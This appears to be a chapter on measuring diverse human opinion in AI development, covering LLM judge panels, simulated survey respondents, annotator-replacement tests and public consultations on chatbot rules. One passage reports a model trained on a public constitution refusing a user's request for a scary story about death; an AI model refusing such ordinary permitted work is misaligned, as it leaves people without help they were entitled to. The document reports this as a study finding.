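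Rater codes are useful even without background information, so the safeguards suggested earlier for annotators' labels also suit evaluations. A team that reports results only for reasonably large groups would not publish an average for the four religious raters in the example. It would say that it had too few religious raters to judge how well the assistant serves religious users.

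## Language models as judges and as stand-ins for people

A team with only four religious raters might ask a language model to supply the missing opinions. The model acts as an LLM judge if the team shows it two replies to a grieving user and asks which is better, and as a simulated respondent if the team asks which reply a religious widow of 70 would prefer. Simulation is harder because the model has to reproduce answers it would not normally give, in roughly the proportions in which real people give them, while a judge only has to give one sensible verdict.

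Both uses can feed a model's existing tendencies back into training and testing. Suppose a judge picks the secular reply in 90% of comparisons. An assistant trained on those choices will probably give secular replies almost every time, because preference optimisation amplifies majority preferences. If the team then tests the assistant with the same judge, it will score well. Simulated respondents can do harm earlier, when the team decides whom to recruit. If a simulated widow rates the secular reply as satisfactory, the team may see no reason to recruit real widows.

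Having people check the model's labels doesn't reliably break this loop. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 350 annotators give 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Models appeared to perform better when scored against these labels.

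### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Many teams use several models as judges and take a majority vote, hoping that the others will outvote any model that makes a mistake. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

One can express the problem as an effective number of votes. Let $e_j$ be 1 when judge $j$ gets an item wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Suppose there are $k$ judges, each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is then

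$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j\right)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)r\big]$$

The average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

A panel of $k$ judges whose errors have a mean pairwise correlation of $r$ is worth $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent votes. Nine judges therefore count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven developers, so the panel was worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.18$ votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes, because the formula approaches $1/r$ as $k$ grows.

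The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the latest. They mostly did language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two replies and were scored against a fixed answer key. The last column of the table shows how accurate a majority vote would have been if the same judges had erred independently.

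| Task | Effective votes, nine models | Effective votes, people | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing a reply (RewardBench) | 1.99 | – | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

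Some of these shared "errors" may be a shared minority reading, since someone who disagrees with the majority on a divisive item isn't necessarily wrong. But that can't explain all of them, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The human figures come from drawing ten human labels at random for each item, so they describe a panel of randomly chosen annotators. Five people with similar backgrounds, like the four Americans and one Australian in the slur example, could have more correlated errors and fewer effective votes.

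Agreement among all nine models was also weak evidence that a label was correct. They all gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Two models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, so the panel was worth only 1.94 votes, less than before.

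More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes from the votes alone. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. A third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. No weighting can correct an error that all nine judges make, such as missing the same slur.

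The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task, but Kohli could identify it only by checking the answers, so a team without human labels would not know which judge to pick.

### Thirty-two judges and three measures

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three inference tasks with more than three times as many judges, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, almost no more than the earlier panel.

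That formula treats all wrong answers alike. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a judge that picks the third makes the same "error" as one that picks the second. Li, Yu and Li therefore also compared the judges with the full human split. One of their measures is the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would, on average, come equally close to that split:

$$\nu=\frac{\text{average of }\,1-\sum_l h_l^2}{\text{average of }\,\sum_l(\bar p_l-h_l)^2}$$

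Here $h_l$ is the share of people who chose label $l$, $\bar p_l$ is the share of judges who did, and the averages are over items. By this measure, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. The projected gain from doubling it to 64 similar judges is at most about 0.1 of a person.

Even this measure can overrate a panel that ignores a minority. Suppose 80% of people prefer the secular reply and 20% the spiritual one, and all 32 judges choose the secular reply. The numerator is $1-0.64-0.04=0.32$ and the denominator is $0.04+0.04=0.08$, so the measure equates the panel with four people. But four randomly chosen people would have a 59% chance of including at least one who prefers the spiritual reply, while the panel includes no judge who chose it.

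The remaining measure reflects how varied the judges' departures from the human split are, but not how large. It gave the highest figures, from 4.2 to 6.5. A panel can score well on it because its members are wrong in different ways, so the measure of closeness is better for estimating human opinion.

Choosing judges carefully helped more than adding judges. For panels of five and seven, Li, Yu and Li started with the most accurate individual models and replaced one or two that tended to err together with models ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. On all four datasets, the best swaps raised the diversity measure by 25 to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They also brought the panel's votes closer to the human split.

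The accuracy gains are between one and eleven items in a thousand. The researchers searched thousands of panels and tested the winners on the same items they had used to choose them, so some of the gain may be luck. A team should check its chosen panel on fresh items.

The evidence from both papers is mostly about language inference, which is very different from judging whether a reply is comforting. Two exceptions are RewardBench and the newer study's fourth dataset, which contains 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. A different set of 32 models was equivalent to only 1.5 people on this fourth dataset by the measure of closeness. This suggests that the problem extends to contested judgments, though one dataset isn't enough to tell how far.

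### Why a judge can look better than people

Before trusting a judge, most teams check how often it agrees with human labels. They usually pool several people's ratings into one label per item, then compare how often the judge agrees with that label to how often people agree with one another, a comparison that favours the judge.

Suppose each person gives the majority view 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people agree with each other 68% of the time. Now suppose a model behaves exactly like one more person, and the team scores it against the majority vote of three people. That vote matches the majority view 89.6% of the time, so the model agrees with it

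$$0.8\times0.896+0.2\times0.104\approx0.74$$

of the time. The model appears to beat people by six points although it is no better than any of them. The pooled label is steadier than any one person's, and only the model gets the benefit of being compared with it.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, make the comparison fairer by scoring people the same way. They hold out each rater in turn and measure how well that rater agrees with the pooled ratings of the others. They apply this to three existing software engineering benchmarks, in which people had rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (the notes programmers write to explain a change).

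On commit messages that people disagreed about, GPT-4's ratings of how well the message explained the reason for a change had an agreement of 0.63 with the pooled human ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A held-out person's agreement with the others' pooled ratings was 0.57, and the difference was not statistically significant. The human raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40, but comparing GPT-4 with that figure overstates its advantage, because the figure measures agreement between individuals rather than with a pooled rating.

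Analysing contested items separately creates another problem. An item counts as contested because the study's raters disagreed, sometimes only because one of them made a mistake. Selecting such items lowers the raters' measured agreement, but the model's ratings do not affect the selection. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out raters by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters' disagreements to identify contested items, that person had a similar lead of 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. The model's lead is therefore not evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

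Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out raters on every criterion, though on one criterion the scores were close (0.75 for the judge and 0.78 for the raters). Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. These results cover only software engineering, where raters often share training and may agree with each other more than members of the public would about a hateful post.

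He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree. The weighting makes the score less sensitive to careless ratings, but also to real disagreement. In their worked example, an item that three people rate 1, 3 and 5 has no weight. Half of the ratings of how well commit messages gave reasons were contested, but they had only 17% of the weight. A judge could handle every divisive item badly and still score well, so it is essential to publish the breakdown by level of agreement alongside the score, as they recommend.

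### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

The check that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose doesn't require the same people to label every item. For each item, a program draws three human labels and measures how well such panels agree across the dataset. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures agreement again. It repeats the procedure many times with different samples of items and labels. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

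$$(R_{\text{mixed}}-R_{\text{human}})+0.1\,(1-R_{\text{human}})>0$$

where each $R$ is Krippendorff's alpha. The second term allows for a small loss of agreement. If the human panels score 0.60, for example, the mixed panels may fall to just above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of the 201 pairings of a model and a dataset, 71 passed the test with step-by-step reasoning and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. Results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one dataset is weak evidence of a pass on another. The test often needed only about 100 items.

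The test works well when there is a correct answer. Omar and colleagues checked 45 combinations of model and prompt against the known contents of a set of photographs. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

But the test rewards agreement, and a model can raise agreement by voting with the majority. Suppose a judge always marks the Australian slur as "not hate". A panel of three drawn from the five annotators includes the Australian 60% of the time. After the judge replaces one member at random, the panel includes her only 40% of the time. Agreement on this item therefore rises, which counts in the judge's favour. A judge that marked the slur as hate would lower agreement. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, models that matched the larger group's labels usually passed,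 while models that matched the smaller group's rarely did when the larger group dominated.

Omar and colleagues say their main test is for preserving what annotators share, and they offer two variants for other purposes. In one, a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. In the other, it has to pass separately within each group of annotators. On the 350 DICES conversations that only American raters judged, four models passed with the whole pool: two versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latino raters.

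A model can fail in one group because the data are too noisy to justify a pass, so a failure doesn't prove that the model misjudges what Latino raters think. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.20, because even random answers can pass when people barely agree, and agreement in DICES was only 0.20. The group results are still a good reason to ask more Latino raters before replacing people with any of those three models.

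### Simulated respondents

To simulate a survey, researchers usually write short descriptions of people, called personas, and ask a model to answer as each one. The personas can match a population's mix of ages, incomes and political parties, but the answers often fail to match its mix of opinions.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reviews several earlier findings of this kind. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated populations varied less than real ones, and in 2025 Julien Boelaert and colleagues found that differences between groups collapsed. Personas can instead exaggerate the differences between groups, according to work cited in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026). In both cases a simulation can lose the disagreement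 within a group, for example by making every religious respondent prefer the prayer.

Jang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models produce answers. They told GPT-4o, now an old model, to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts. But when they asked it to describe a distribution in a single answer, such as a list of probabilities, the description was nearly always close to the target.

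The same gap appeared on 100 questions from Pew surveys of American opinion, each with a five-point scale. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different personas, then compared its answers with the real ones using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance was 46% for the personas, but 22% when the researchers instead asked the model once per question how Americans would answer. Matching the personas to people who had answered each question did not help.

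In a smaller test, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 attempts. A persona defined by six traits, such as age and party, stands for many people who disagree with one another. A model that always gives the same answer represents only one of them, since a single real person would often repeat an answer too.

Post-training seems to make models worse at matching a requested distribution. In the OLMo-2 family, the distance from the requested distributions grew at every stage after initial training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Extra training on code, without instructions, did not have this effect on a Qwen model. The cause may be related to the way preference optimisation narrows models' default answers, but the distance also grew when developers trained models only to imitate good answers.

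If a project needs a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options and the question's wording. This cut the distance from 46% to 36%, and the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans followed the real gap more closely.

Asking for a description is clearly better than polling personas, but an error of 22% is still large. On a question with two answers, 35% support for the spiritual reply would be reported as 13% or 57%. A team also cannot check a description of a group it has never surveyed. The main comparison was about Americans as a whole, for whom models have far more text to learn from than for a small community.

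### When a model beats members of the group

There is also good evidence for using models as stand-ins for people. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that models can predict a group's overall opinion on a subjective question better than human annotators can, including those who belong to the group. They describe the conditions under which this happens and find them common in practice.

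A model can estimate a group's average opinion better than a member of the group can, because the member may rely heavily on her own opinion, which could be far from the average. Suppose ratings within the group have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, each member guesses her own rating, and the model's estimate is always 0.5 points too high. A single member's typical error is then 1.2 points, more than twice the model's. Averaging the answers of $n$ members reduces the typical error to $1.2/\sqrt n$, so it takes about six members to match the model. A larger sample would do better still, whereas asking the model repeatedly would leave its error at 0.5.

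*From Fallback to Frontline* explains the apparent conflict with the failures of simulated individuals by noting that a group's average is easier to estimate than the full spread of its members' opinions. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that one description beats many simulated answers, and Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that demographic profiles helped models predict average labels but not individual ones.

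A team could therefore use a model to estimate roughly where groups differ before it pays for a survey. The estimate can't replace the survey if the team also needs to know how much people within a group disagree. Someone who is bad at guessing her group's average may still know something the others don't, like the annotator who recognises the slur. Amin and colleagues themselves recommend careful use and rigorous validation.

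### Directing human labels to where a model is weakest

Mehrotra and colleagues' perspective-driven inference combines cheap model labels with a limited number of human ones to estimate each group's average rating instead of a single correct label.

A model first labels every text. The team then collects some human labels at random and records how far the model's label was from each person's. The team uses these errors to train a second, simpler model that predicts the size of the error from annotators' demographic traits. The team spends the rest of its budget in batches, mostly on annotators for whom the predicted error is large, and updates the predictions after each batch.

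This deliberately produces an unbalanced sample, which the method corrects with weights. A label from a person who had a probability $\pi_i$ of being asked about a given text gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$. Suppose there are 100 possible labels from older women, each with a 40% chance of selection, and 100 from older men, each with a 10% chance. The team collects about 40 labels from women and 10 from men. If the women's ratings average 2 and the men's average 4, the plain average is 2.4. Weights of 2.5 for the women and 10 for the men make each group count as 100 labels and give the correct average of 3.

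The estimate for group $g$ then combines the human and model labels:

$$\hat\theta_g=\bar H_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,\big(\bar M_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar M_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

$\bar H$ is the weighted average of the human labels. The two $\bar M$ terms are weighted averages of the model's labels, one for the texts that people also labelled and one for the texts they didn't. The model's labels help correct for differences between these two sets of texts. If the model rates every text one point too high, the error appears in both $\bar M$ averages and cancels out. The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and a value near zero means the estimate makes little use of the model's labels.

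Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ratings of how polite emails were and 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, using GPT-5.2 and 200 human labels for each task. The table shows the average error in percentage points. Of the age groups, the model represented people aged 50 and over worst.

| Method | Politeness, aged 50+ | Politeness, average of age groups | Offensiveness, aged 50+ | Offensiveness, average of age groups |
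|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.5 | 7.5 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Model with personas | 12.9 | 7.0 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Correction with human labels collected at random | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Perspective-driven inference | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

For offensiveness, nearly all the improvement came from correcting the model with human labels. Directing the labels to older people reduced the error for this group by another 0.4 points but raised the average error by about 2 points. For politeness, directing the labels this way helped older people more but hardly beat the uncorrected model. Personas helped GPT-5.2 little and could make other models much less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5's error on offensiveness was 5.3 points with a few examples and 48.4 with personas.

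The method can help only if the model's errors differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues checked three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit, and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. On the sarcasm data, where the gaps were largest, the method collected 38% more labels from Black evaluators than random sampling did, but the error for that group fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points. A team can look for such gaps in its first random batch and keep sampling at random if it finds none.

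A large error can also mean that members of a group disagree, in which case more labels make the average more precise but don't explain the disagreement. The method gives more work to groups that models already serve badly, and Mehrotra and colleagues say that annotators' pay should reflect this. It can also learn only from the annotators a team already has. If none of them is an Aboriginal Australian, the error predictor has no evidence that the model mishandles the slur, and the method will assign the remaining labelling to other groups.

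## Public consultation on how AI should behave

A developer can ask people what rules an assistant should follow, instead of having them label replies one at a time. One rule can affect millions of conversations, so losing a view in a consultation may matter more than losing it from a single label. Suppose an Aboriginal Australian wants a company's assistant to treat the slur from the earlier example as hateful. Her proposal becomes a rule only if the company invites her, lets her raise the subject, keeps her proposal when it edits the list of submissions, counts votes in a way that gives the proposal a chance, and adopts the result.

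### Three consultations

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they used the results to train a model. They used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model chooses between two responses by applying a principle from a written list, the constitution. These choices replace some of the human preferences used in training.

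*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) involved far fewer people but let them discuss their views. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the Google DeepMind team held eight 90-minute video sessions with 44 people in the United States, with separate sessions for female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

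| | Huang and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Proposed rules and voted on them | Discussed sample chatbot conversations | Ranked four replies to each prompt and gave reasons |
| Who wrote the rules | Participants, with editing by researchers | Researchers, from participants' comments | Researchers and a language model |
| What a rule needed to survive | High approval in both opinion groups | One of two researchers had to find it in the discussion | Shared support, then approval inside the company |
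| Result | 75 principles and an experimental model | 38 rules, but no trained model | Some changes to the Model Spec |

### Who attends and who sets the question

Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk answers. The filter probably excluded many people whom chatbots will still affect. Huang and colleagues assumed it would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about the technology and discussing it.

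OpenAI's participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. About a third lived in the United States. The STELA participants also had to speak fluent English. The researchers chose them by group membership, which does not guarantee a standpoint. Nine to twelve people per community can raise problems that outsiders would miss, but they can't show how opinions differ within that community.

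The organisers also influenced what people proposed. Huang and colleagues started the vote with 21 example statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They think these examples made little difference, because the final list had 275 statements. But in pilots without examples, confused participants proposed rules outside the project's scope, so the examples evidently affected what people wrote.

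For STELA, outside experts listed kinds of harmful speech about each community. A language model generated conversations on those themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. In the first session with each community, the moderator asked which themes were missing. The researchers used the answers to prepare the second session, so participants had some control over the agenda.

OpenAI's participants had less control. They saw prompts that OpenAI had selected, rather than the Model Spec itself. Each prompt came with one reply from GPT-4o and three that a model had written to represent different opinions. The replies varied, but someone who cared about a slur that appeared in none of the prompts had little chance to mention it.

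### From statements to rules

Participants in the Anthropic project submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that a constitution could not implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity. There was a sound technical reason to remove the last group, but the company lost a chance to learn how many people wanted such a feature.

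The researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had submitted it. Ten statements about objectivity became four. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the constitution didn't record which ideas mattered most to people. Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as a comparison. A ban on AI controlling humans became an instruction to pick the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", so the model has to prefer one response even if both are somewhat controlling.

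The STELA researchers derived rules from the discussions rather than from a vote. Two of them drafted rules independently and kept any rule that either had found, so a concern could survive even if only one community raised it, as with the Latino participants' objection to the term "illegal aliens". The discussions also brought out reasons that a vote on a chatbot's answer would not have recorded. In one sample conversation, a chatbot said that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because they have less access to computers. A participant called this partly correct but pointed out that states do not provide the same services to Black schools.

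Four outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said. Bergman and colleagues concede that the process was not fully participatory, because participants did not propose rules themselves.

OpenAI's data show most clearly what condensing a list removes. In the same study, participants also rated what a good reply to each prompt should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released two versions of these criteria in *CoVal*. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four that are highly rated and compatible. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

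In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The full list of criteria for the answer includes both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold. Both criteria had positive average ratings, but neither is in the core list. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary. The core list leaves out both requests but keeps a suggestion to use simple analogies, which presumably nobody objected to.

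Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people to rank a new set of replies to 140 of the prompts. The core criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking as well as the full criteria did, ordering 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 75%. This does not show that the discarded criteria were unimportant, because a minority has little influence on an average ranking. The test also probably included few replies that only a minority would have liked, since the three replies to each prompt were the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it.

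### Group-informed consensus

Huang and colleagues chose their final statements with a formula from Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. Polis places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divides them into groups. It scores each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated approval in every group:

$$C(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

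This score is called group-informed or group-aware consensus. The table gives three examples in which group A has twice as many members as group B.

| Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Overall approval | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 20% | 67% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 95% | 38% | 0.095 |

An ordinary vote would rank the second statement above the first, although four in five members of group B do not support it. The formula reverses that order, so the larger group cannot impose its preference just by having more members.

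The same multiplication gives the third statement the lowest score of the three, even though nearly all of group B agrees with it. This is a problem if the statement is the proposed rule about the slur and group B consists of people who know the word. The score also doesn't reflect why group A withheld its approval. It would be the same whether 90% of group A disagreed, or 5% disagreed and 85% passed because they had never seen the word.

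A consultation could separate these cases by also multiplying together the share of each group that did not disagree. If nobody in group B disagreed, this second score would be 0.95 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. A high second score would mean that the rule lacks informed support rather than facing opposition, and that the organisers should explain the word and ask again. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people passed on, but they published the votes, so others can do that analysis.

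The researchers accepted public statements that scored at least 0.723, which requires about 85% approval in each of two groups. They chose this cutoff to match the size of Anthropic's existing constitution, not as a standard of consensus. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This made the two models easier to compare, but it meant that the number of ideas in the company's document determined how much of the public's input was kept.

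Polis found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. At this threshold, a statement fails if more than 27.7% of either group withhold approval, even if everyone else agrees. Just under 10% of all participants could therefore block a statement if they all belonged to the smaller group. If the same number of people were split between the groups in proportion to group size, about 90% of each group would approve and the statement would pass with a score of 0.81.

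The formula therefore protects a minority only when Polis identifies it as a group. Polis forms groups from people's votes on all the statements, and Aboriginal Australians may vote like everyone else on whether a chatbot should be polite. A statement with 90% approval in every group also scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five, so whether it passes could depend on how many groups the software divides the same people into.

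*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective process as a kind of majority rule. That is true within each group, where the views of a small minority count for little. Between groups, the rule is much stricter than a majority vote and tends to leave things out.

The statements that failed for lack of consensus included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Dropping both avoided taking a side but left the model without guidance on how to resolve the conflict. The public constitution also lacks the researchers' own seed statements about prioritising marginalised communities and respecting non-Western perspectives, whereas Anthropic's constitution has four principles about non-Western audiences. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which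 is hard to dispute but also hard to apply.

### What the consultations changed

Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public consultation and the other written by Anthropic. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, which the public constitution mentions and Anthropic's does not. The models are now old, but the comparison is still informative. It covers only two lists of principles and one bias test, however, so it does not show that public consultation generally reduces bias.

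Other results were less expected. The public model's answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans' opinions than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give political opinions more often. The public had also approved a principle favouring the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. Some people who voted for the principle would probably have objected to that refusal, but they had voted without seeing examples of how a model might apply it.

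Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on constitutions. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had added a principle about disability from the project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Bergman and colleagues trained no model, so their results concern only the rules. They sorted their rules and those of three developers into categories. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the STELA entries, 4% of those for DeepMind's Sparrow, and none of those for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. The developers' rules focused more on preventing harm. The sample conversations were about prejudice, which may have led participants to talk about impartiality. But the public constitution also stressed impartiality more than Anthropic's did, and its participants had not seen those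 conversations. Finding this emphasis with two different methods makes it more likely that developers had overlooked something people wanted.

The STELA participants' rules did not cover human rights, including privacy, an important subject that appeared in some developers' rules. Bergman and colleagues also had experts review the participants' rules against legal and human-rights standards, but left the experts' advice out of the final list because it did not come from participants.

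OpenAI had a reasoning model use the Model Spec to rank the same replies that participants had ranked. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the model had already learned from human preferences and may have followed those where the Spec was vague.

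To propose changes, researchers read the participants' reasons and separately used a model to look for patterns in the disagreements. The researchers noticed, for example, that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI then adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not adopt proposals to allow political content tailored to an audience or erotica for consenting adults. It was concerned that the political content could be used for manipulation on a large scale, which people judging one reply at a time would have had little reason to consider.

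OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for future research. It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. Public input is one of several sources they consider.

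It also distinguishes hard rules from defaults, which users can change. This limits the harm to people whose preferred default wasn't chosen, but it doesn't help with shared decisions, such as whether a post is hateful.

### The Habermas Machine

Participants in a consultation by vote can't explain to one another why a statement matters. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of the Habermas Machine, a system that collects people's reasons and tries to write a statement they can all accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion.

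In small groups, people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predictions to select a few drafts, which the participants ranked themselves. They then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, which the system used to produce revised versions for another vote.

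The experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers also compared the wording of the statements with that of the opinions and criticisms, and found that the revised statements gave minority criticisms more weight than the minority's share of the group.

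This is an advantage over a vote count. If an American group's first statement called the Australian post harmless, the one member who knew the slur could explain it in her criticism, and the other four could then read her explanation in the revised statement.

But similar wording does not show that the minority got what it wanted. A revised statement might include the words "some people find this word offensive" and still recommend leaving the post up. The system also selects drafts by predicting each person's preferences, and Lowmanstone and colleagues found that people with unusual views are the hardest to predict. Participants did not talk to one another, so they depended on the system to pass on their reasons. A consultation that used the system could publish the original criticisms beside the final statement and ask the critics whether the statement answered them.

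### The case for bridging and the case against it

Polis and the Habermas Machine both use bridging, which means favouring positions that people who usually disagree can all support. Huang and colleagues argue that people who feel left out are less likely to reject rules with such support. A developer also needs rules that a model can follow all at once. In the full version of the OpenAI criteria, some requests for the same reply contradict each other, so no reply could meet them all.

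Fazelpour and Fleisher object that methods of this kind avoid the tyranny of the majority but still remove disagreement, because they look for agreement between judgments without giving people a proper chance to argue. The process may miss what a dissenter knows, as can happen when annotators work alone. Fazelpour and Fleisher see the structured discussions in STELA as more promising.

The objection applies more to Polis than to the Habermas Machine, which at least passes written criticism back to the group. It also applies more to how a developer reports a consultation than to how it chooses default rules. A company can select rules by bridging and still publish the statements that failed, but it misreports the consultation if it presents the rules that passed as everything the public wanted. Huang and colleagues come close to doing this when they take low polarisation as a sign of common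 ground on how AI should behave. Most people will agree that an assistant should be respectful but may disagree about which replies are.

Discussion is only a partial alternative. The 44 people in STELA did not have to reach a consensus, and Bergman and colleagues left conflicts between their rules unresolved, so someone would still have had to choose between those rules before training a model. Discussion among a thousand people is also expensive, and it brings the same risks of conformity that arise among annotators.

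Bridging is therefore a reasonable way to choose defaults on matters of general taste, such as how formal an assistant should be, but a poor way to decide whether to believe a small group about a harm that others have not experienced. When a proposed rule addresses such a harm, the developer should first find out whether the others object to the rule or just don't know about the harm. If the rule would protect the group with little burden on anyone else, low approval from other groups is a weak reason to reject it.

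### Ways to keep dissent

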